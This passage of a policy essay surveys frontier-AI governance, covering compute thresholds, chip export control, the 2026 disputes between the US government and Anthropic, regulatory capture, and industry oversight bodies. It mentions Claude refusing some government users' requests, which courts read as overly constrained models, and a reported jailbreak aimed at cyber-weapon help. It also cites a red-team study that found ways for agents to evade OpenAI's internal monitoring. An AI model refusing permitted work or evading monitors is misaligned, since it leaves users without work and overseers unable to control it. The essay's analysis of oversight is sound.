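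These studies are a good warning against rules that apply to every business that uses AI, since a fixed cost that Google barely notices can stop a two-person company from launching. But they don't apply well to laws on frontier models. SB 53's revenue test exempts small developers from most of its duties, and a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training won't give up because it has to write a safety report. Small developers would be at risk if legislators lowered the compute threshold to keep up with better methods and didn't keep the revenue test.

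### Customers and chips

GDPR also shows how far a government can reach by controlling access to customers. Companies around the world changed their privacy practices to sell to Europeans, and many found it simpler to follow one set of rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It is strongest when the market is too large to abandon and making separate versions of the product is expensive.

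Frontier developers need a lot of revenue, so they have good reason to stay in Europe, but they can still withhold individual products there. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new models that handle images to people and companies based in the EU, blaming unclear rules. Governments also can't use market access to influence developers that don't need customers, such as military laboratories.

Governments can also control AI development through chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is unusually easy to govern because officials can detect it, count it and restrict access to it, and because very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines that TSMC needs. A handful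 of governments can therefore restrict what developers in almost any country can train, without that country's consent. The United States has used this power against China since October 2022.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of them 100 days. With servers and cooling, they would draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10²⁵ operations over the same period needs only about 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and thousands of ordinary data centers are that big. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the first American export limits.

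Anthropic's disclosure also matters beyond California's definition. As backslashN points out, many proposals for an international agreement depend on monitoring every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. One of them, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that nobody outside the monitored clusters could use them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations and the requirement keeps falling, inspectors will have to monitor many more clusters. Controlling chips can still limit how many copies of a model a rival can run, but it mostly delays the rival's progress rather than preventing it.

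### Agreements between governments

Governments could fill the remaining gaps by agreeing on common rules, but so far they have mostly issued non-binding statements. At Bletchley Park in England in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but it created no duties. At a later summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it lets each country choose how to apply the rules to private companies, and China hasn't signed it.

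The newest proposal came from Britain on November 30, 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* from the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so an agreement there would cover nearly every frontier developer. But the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its decisions.

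Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until Parliament passes such a law, AISI will keep testing the models that companies choose to give it.

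## What restrains the government when it takes control?

In 2026 the American government blacklisted Anthropic, forced two of the company's models offline for more than two weeks, and reportedly asked two developers to pause a line of research. People who want the state to govern AI usually assume that it will act in the public interest and follow rules. These disputes are the best evidence so far of whether it does.

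### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked the company to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of its models. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. The company would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks without a human decision.

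Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon by itself. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law offers little protection where the law doesn't cover what AI can do. For example, American agencies can already buy some phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn millions of these records into a file on each person.

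On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

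Hegseth's argument was better than his threats. He wrote that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". This is close to Morris Cohen's objection that people who own what others depend on end up governing those others. A company that sells to an army and keeps a veto over how it fights has power that no voter gave it. But Congress hadn't decided these questions either, so the decision fell to either a company's executives or a cabinet secretary.

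Anthropic refused on February 26. Over the following week the government took four measures against it, which have fared differently in court.

| Measure | What it did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's directive, February 27 | Ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology | Judge Rita Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's directive, February 27 | Barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
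| Designation under section 3252, a military procurement law | Excluded Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Excluded Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them | An appeals court upheld it, so it stands |

### Why the courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. According to Lawfare, no American company was previously known to have received either kind of designation.

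Lin, a district judge in San Francisco, ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government justified the designation with a four-page memo by a senior official, Emil Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice, Michael emailed Dario Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, officials were discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model.

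Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, and can't see what users ask it. The government dropped the memo's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin concluded that the government's remaining complaint was about the company's attitude.

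On September 25, two of three D.C. Circuit judges reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reasoned that the department couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed, because the restrictions Anthropic trains into it had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and because there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in a military operation already under way. The majority saw no retaliation, because the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

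The courts saw some of the same incidents differently. Lin noted that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model when Claude refused its requests, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to the operation.

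The statutes also differ in wording. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 act covers "any person" who may sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it, which makes the act easier to apply to a supplier that is open about its restrictions. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

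The majority gives a good reason for an army not to buy Claude, because a commander shouldn't have to wonder whether a tool will refuse an order. That is a weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a possible saboteur, since the company had put its restrictions in the contract. The argument from unpredictability is also too broad. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If that is enough to justify exclusion, a secretary could exclude any AI company. Anthropic makes this point in its petition for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

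Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is true, but the department could have dealt with the uncertainty by changing suppliers, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to choose any AI company. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the February announcements.

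Unlike other customers, a government can order companies to stop buying from a supplier. Hegseth tried to do this with his directive, but the government's lawyers would not defend all of it. They told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided when the article appeared on November 20.

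### The export order

The government's other move against Anthropic took effect within hours. On Friday evening, June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to switch off both models for everyone.

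The department has not published the order or its legal basis, most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets officials "inform" a single company by letter that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without a published draft or public comment. Officials had used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

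Export law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This rule applies most clearly to a model's weights, which are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on the weights alone would have affected only some employees, perhaps including people needed to fix the problem. The law might also cover dangerous answers from a model, such as working attack code. It is much less clear whether merely using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

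The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. He said the jailbreak could help produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

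The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. An outside tester such as AISI could probably have settled much of the disagreement within days. Instead, they had to rely on each other's claims while already fighting in court. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking capabilities.

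None of this proves that officials acted out of spite. They may have believed Amazon's warning, and an agency that waits for certainty about a cyber weapon may act too late. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief for Anthropic in the Pentagon case, still thought the export order had a plausible legal basis. But because officials published neither the order nor a standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether they were responding to a danger or retaliating.

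The department withdrew the order on June 30, after 18 days, and access began to return the next day. The withdrawal did not settle whether the law had allowed the order.

### A letter and a rule

A letter lets officials suspend one developer's model and leave a rival's alone without explaining why. A published rule could prevent this. Suppose a rule required developers to suspend any model from which outside testers could get working attack code in more than 5% of attempts. If testers succeeded 8% of the time with Fable 5 and 9% with a rival's model, officials would have to suspend both. At 3% each, they could suspend neither.

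With a rule, developers also know in advance what they have to do. A company can test its safeguards against a 5% limit before release, but it can't prepare for a standard it first learns about in a letter from officials. And a company that thinks officials have misapplied a rule can ask a court to compare the decision with the text. Export law makes such a challenge unusually difficult, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 act from the general law that lets courts review agency actions. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that is much harder to win than an argument that an agency got the facts wrong.

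The best defense of the letter is that the government had to act quickly. Writing a rule takes months, and if the jailbreak had been as bad as Sacks said, even a week would have been too long. There is also some justification for secrecy, since describing a jailbreak in public would help people use it. But an emergency order doesn't have to be secret or aimed at one company. When the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, it published its order and its reasons, and the order applied to every American airline flying the plane. The Commerce Department could have published the level of danger that justified a suspension while keeping the jailbreak method secret.

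An executive order of June 2, ten days before the letter, had created a gentler procedure in which developers can volunteer their models for government review under a confidential framework. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also keeps developers from seeing what satisfied the reviewers in other cases. Smaller labs have complained about the framework. Startups need to be able to look up what officials expect because, unlike large companies, they can't afford staff who talk to those officials every week.

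Such a review may also not be fully voluntary. After what happened to Fable 5, a developer has good reason to accept an invitation from the government.

### A request from the NSA

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Only a small team coordinating with the agency would do any further work, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

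On December 5 the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

This looks like a fairly healthy exchange. The companies reported a danger, the agency asked for more caution than they wanted, and they took some precautions of their own. But the NSA has mixed interests, because it protects American communications and breaks other countries' codes. A flaw that nobody else knows about is useful for codebreaking, so the agency might want to keep it quiet for longer than the public would. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi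 Goldwasser, argues for careful disclosure without slowing research, since no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

The government has tried to control software before. In the 1990s it treated encryption software as a weapon for export purposes, and Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued for the right to publish a program. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, holding that the licensing rules restrained speech in advance without adequate safeguards. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The panel had objected that officials had wide discretion, with no firm deadline and no real court review, and the same objections would apply to the June letter.

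### Regulatory capture

Officials could bully companies, but there is also a danger that companies end up controlling the officials, which economists call regulatory capture. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argues that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They may want subsidies, help in fixing prices, limits on new competitors, or restrictions on substitutes for their products.

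Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers used many trucks. They also tended to be looser where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, since trucks then competed with trains mainly on short trips. If legislators had cared only about protecting roads, the interests of farmers and railroads shouldn't have mattered.

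Companies have an advantage in lobbying because they are few and each has a lot at stake. Suppose a rule moves $500 million a year from 250 million adults to five AI developers. Each adult loses $2 a year, which is too little to justify calling a legislator. Each developer gains $100 million a year and can hire many lobbyists for a fraction of that.

Applied to AI, Stigler's theory predicts that leading developers will ask for expensive licenses and for limits on open-weight models, the obvious substitute for their products. OpenAI and Microsoft did ask for licensing in 2023, but they later asked for less, and companies have put much of their effort into weakening or overriding state laws. This lobbying fits better with the findings of *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande, 2024), a study based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. The experts worried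 mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals.

The experts also described how companies gain influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means getting policymakers to focus on some problems and ignore others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned corporate influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The study records opinions, so it can't show how often these methods work. But companies' control of information is hard to dispute when a government depends on developers for access to the models it wants to test.

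Political spending by AI companies and their investors has grown quickly. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, though much of it went to issues other than AI. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws, with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Voters at least hear more than one view, but AI companies and their investors are paying for a large part of the campaigning on both sides.

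Supporters of the market frame often cite regulatory capture as a reason not to create a regulator. This is a good argument against a license so expensive that only today's leading companies can afford it, since that could leave the public worse off than no license at all. The argument is weak when capture takes the form that most worried the experts, in which the regulator lets companies do what they like. The public is then roughly where it would be without a regulator, except that people may wrongly believe somebody is checking.

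### When the state becomes an owner

A government that distrusts both companies and regulators might take ownership of the technology. The United States has taken some steps in this direction. In August 2025 it turned grants and other funds promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10%, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Pentagon was thinking about stakes in defense contractors. That month Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses.

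The Nvidia deal lets the government profit from a business it regulates. Export controls exist to keep dangerous technology away from rivals, but under the deal the government receives $150 million for every $1 billion of sales it approves. An equity stake in an AI developer would create a similar conflict of interest, since every delay to a release would reduce the value of the government's shares.

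Some people expect the government to go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence. He argued that no startup could keep such a system safe from foreign spies or be trusted with that much power, and imagined an arrangement closer to defense contracting than to an outright seizure.

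Economic theory gives this view some support. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) extends the earlier theory of residual control rights to public services. A private owner has strong reasons both to cut costs and to improve quality, but if a contract can't fully specify quality, the owner may cut costs in ways that damage it. A public manager has weaker reasons to do either, so public ownership is better when cost-cutting could do great harm and innovation matters little. The paper finds the case for public ownership very strong for the armed forces and police, and reasonable for prisons. Frontier AI meets only the first condition, because skimping on safety could be disastrous but innovation also matters a great deal, including in safety.

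The theory also assumes that the government wants what is good for society. That assumption matters because public ownership removes most of the restraints on a private owner. Customers can't switch if the government has the only model, and investors can't sell. Victims have trouble suing because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence, exempts decisions that involve policy judgment. In 1984 a judge awarded damages to some of the people who blamed their cancers on fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. An appeals court overturned the award in 1987 because of that exemption, and the victims got nothing until Congress created a compensation fund in 1990.

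Nuclear power also shows how hard it is for an owner to regulate itself. After the Second World War, Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission control of nuclear materials and weapons, and later had it both promote and regulate civilian reactors. Critics complained that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation. In 1974 Congress abolished it and made a separate agency responsible for regulating safety. A nationalized AI project would put the government back in the commission's position, with the added difficulty that much of the work would be secret.

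A president can't take over a company without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked that authority. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was more serious because Congress had passed that law, though nobody has tested whether it lets the government make a company remove restrictions from an AI model.

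### Would better laws have prevented this?

People who want the state to govern AI can reply that the problem was how officials used their discretion rather than the law itself, because in 2026 officials improvised with powers Congress had granted for other purposes. On this view, the disputes strengthen the case for a proper AI law.

The reply works well for the export order. Congress had never decided when the government may withdraw a frontier model, so the Commerce Department used an export law. Rozenshtein agrees and wants Congress to provide real standards and a defined process. So does Amodei, who called for a power to block releases and also demanded protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

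It works less well for the Pentagon dispute, where the law already had many of the features reformers ask for. Congress had defined a supply chain risk and required a written finding that the exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Hegseth still announced the result before his department had written down its reasons, and an appeals court upheld one version of it. Officials can still exercise discretion when a statute contains a word as flexible as "manipulate".

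Still, the law restrained the government a good deal. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, four weeks after the directives, and later ruled against three of the four measures. In many countries, a company that defied the defense ministry would have had no such protection. It helped that Anthropic could afford to fight in two courts at once, which a startup with one government contract probably couldn't.

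The bills now before Congress would fix only some of these problems. The three main bills would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the June letter and whose secretary the president can fire. The SAFE AI Act's test for blocking a release, unacceptable danger, is also very broad. Officials need that breadth to deal with dangers nobody has foreseen, but they could also use it against a company the president dislikes. Congress could limit that risk by requiring the secretary to publish reasons, treat similar models alike, and go before a judge within a few days to keep an emergency order in force.

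None of these protections would have settled the original dispute over what the government itself may do with a model. AI laws tend to contain little about this. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A law with that exemption could regulate everything Anthropic sells to hospitals and banks and still leave the Pentagon's use of Claude to be decided by contract.

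## Arrangements between and beyond market and state

Owners of AI may harm outsiders if no one restrains them, and officials strong enough to restrain them may abuse their power. To limit both dangers, several proposals would give part of the work of governing AI to people who are neither owners nor officials.

### Private harm and state abuse

Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues drew this dilemma as a curve in *The New Comparative Economics* (2003). They use "disorder" for losses that private people and companies inflict on others, for example through theft, accidents or monopoly prices. They use "dictatorship" for losses the state inflicts, for example by seizing property. Dictatorship also includes losses that companies inflict through the state, as when a captured regulator keeps out their competitors.

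The paper ranks four ways of controlling business by how much power each gives officials. Its example is a company that might lie about its finances when it sells shares. Under market discipline, the company tells the truth because it will want to raise money again. Under private litigation, investors who lost money can sue. Under regulation, an agency decides what the company must disclose, inspects its books and punishes lies. Under state ownership, the government takes over the sale of shares.

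Each step should reduce disorder and increase dictatorship. A graph with dictatorship along the bottom and disorder up the side therefore shows a falling curve, which the paper calls the institutional possibility frontier. The curve usually flattens because a state's first powers prevent more harm than later ones. The best point has the lowest total loss, so it makes sense to give officials more power as long as this prevents more private harm than it adds in abuse.

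The invented figures below show how the best choice could differ between two AI products. Each cell is the sum of the loss from private harm and the loss from state abuse.

| Strategy | Ordinary chatbot | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Market discipline | 12 + 0 = 12 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Lawsuits | 5 + 2 = 7 | 80 + 2 = 82 |
| Regulation | 3 + 8 = 11 | 30 + 15 = 45 |
| State ownership | 2 + 20 = 22 | 20 + 45 = 65 |

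For the chatbot, moving from lawsuits to regulation prevents 2 units of harm but adds 6 units of abuse, so lawsuits are best. For the frontier model, the same move prevents 50 units of harm and adds 13 units of abuse, so regulation is better than lawsuits.

Frontier AI probably needs something close to regulation, because lawsuits do little to prevent harms that are rare and enormous. But the potential for abuse is also larger, since a government that controls these models could use them to watch its own citizens. Nobody has measured the losses from either the harms or the abuse, and much of the disagreement about AI policy is about their size. Someone who thinks disasters are ten times less likely would divide the frontier model's harm figures by ten, which would make the total loss 18 under regulation, compared with 10 under lawsuits or market discipline.

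The curve's position also differs between countries. Djankov and colleagues argue that Sweden could get decent results from either extreme, while some countries would do badly even with the best possible balance. A government can also fall short of the best results possible on its curve, as the Commerce Department probably did when it sent Anthropic a secret letter instead of publishing a rule.

The four strategies can also be combined. For example, a regulator might write the rules for selling shares and leave investors to enforce them in court. So some combination might prevent nearly as much harm from AI as a regulator would, while giving officials less power.

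### Private regulators with a public license

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed such an arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set targets for outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules for its clients and check that they follow them. A regulator whose clients missed the targets could lose its license.

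The private regulators compete for clients, so one that invents a cheaper way to test models properly will win business. Officials only have to know whether a model turned out to be safe, not how to make it safe. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would be a weaker version of these regulators, because they would need a government license but would not write the rules.

The danger is that developers will choose whichever regulator asks least of them. This has happened with medical devices in the European Union, where private companies called notified bodies certify products such as hip implants. A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state, and pays it for the work. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a hip implant, modeled on one that had been recalled for harming patients, and found a notified body willing to certify it. The EU later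 tightened its supervision of these companies. There were then too few of them to handle the work, so the EU had to extend the deadlines for existing devices, in some cases to 2028.

One way to stop this kind of shopping is to take away the choice. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

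This is good evidence for assigning AI evaluators to companies at random, as Anthropic's policy framework proposed. But random assignment would remove much of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators inventive, since a regulator with guaranteed clients has less reason to improve.

The government would also struggle to judge results when harm is rare. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. The chance that neither group causes one in ten years is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰, or about 74%, so the government would probably be comparing two records with no disasters. It would have to judge the regulators' tests instead, which takes the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary. Regulatory markets therefore suit self-driving cars, which have frequent small accidents, better than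 models that might help start a pandemic.

### An industry body under public supervision

American finance combines private regulation with government oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that writes rules for brokerages, inspects them and can fine or expel them. Brokerages fund it, and those that deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and that Congress has used the same model for the electricity grid and horse racing.

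Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a similar "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Developers of frontier models would join and fund it, its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives, and a government agency would have a final veto. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework and properly tested the model.

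The main attraction of having an industry body write AI rules under a government agency's supervision is expertise. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, which Congress won't pay a civil servant but an industry body could. The arrangement could also protect the rules from political pressure. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so Thomas argues that independence would have to come from the industry body's board, whose members the president couldn't fire. The agency could set deadlines for new rules and write the rules itself if the body failed to, which would give the industry a reason to keep working on them.

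FINRA's record is mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public database of advisers' disciplinary histories and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the data behind these findings, but a penalty that lets so many offenders return would be far too weak for an AI developer that risked a catastrophe.

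FINRA and its predecessor also examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without exposing the huge fraud in his investment business. FINRA said it had no authority over that business. The SEC did have authority and had received detailed tips, but it missed the fraud too, so the case doesn't show that a purely public regulator would have done better.

Google's version would start with weaker checks than FINRA's. At first, auditors would examine only whether a company had followed its own framework. The company could correct problems before the auditors finished their report, and the report would stay confidential. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, described the audits as "voluntary" when introducing the plan. The plan could initially define a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁶ operations, although Google considers compute an inadequate measure. Anthropic says most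 of the models it released this year fall below that threshold. Google's plan also steers lawmakers toward frontier risks by separating them from everyday ones, according to a critique in Tech Policy Press.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took up the idea in July. Developers would at first share models voluntarily with the new body up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the proposal (Fortune, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly helped develop a version of the body that would answer to the SEC.

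OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to start by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and that a draft executive order for a federally supervised body had failed to win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI has confirmed that the companies were working together, but the name and the details come from the unnamed sources.

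The proposed authority would write standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. 李's fuller account of the leak, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, says the planners disagreed about whether the authority should test models itself. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of evaluations.

Stan notes that nobody has specified the authority's enforcement powers. This is a serious gap because a developer could presumably leave the new authority and carry on selling its models, whereas a brokerage that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public. FINRA's power also depends on its supervisor, the SEC. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

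Without a government behind it, the authority might also break the law. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a promise by three leading developers to delay their products could look like collusion. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has already accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Thomas wants Congress to make membership compulsory and exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Until then, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic.

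### Assessors inside the companies

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. But a group that sees only the model can't tell whether the company supervises it properly. The evaluation group METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning.

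Later that year, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that nobody was monitoring the company's reinforcement learning runs when the test began, which a regulator that tested only finished models would have missed. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

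Anthropic made a more lasting arrangement on October 15. Six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic compared their role to that of examiners who work inside large banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

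| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Each group publishes independently |
| What the company can withhold | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Delay | | OpenAI can request one |

Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

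Companies have good reasons to redact some details, such as those that would help someone steal a model's weights. But readers can't tell whether a passage was removed for security or to avoid embarrassment. METR partly solves this by stating whether the missing material mattered. In its spring report, it says that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw five passages that the public version left out, and it tried to mark which of its conclusions relied on private evidence.

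The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank must admit its examiners, whose agency can order it to change, whereas METR is at Anthropic by agreement and can't order the company to do anything. An assessor that depends on an invitation also has a reason not to be too harsh, especially if its other work needs the same company's models. Even examiners with legal authority miss things. Dozens of them worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when one of its trading desks lost about $6 billion.

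A law could make access compulsory, as the SAFE AI Act would for government evaluators. It could also let an outside judge, rather than the company being assessed, settle disputes over redactions.

### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

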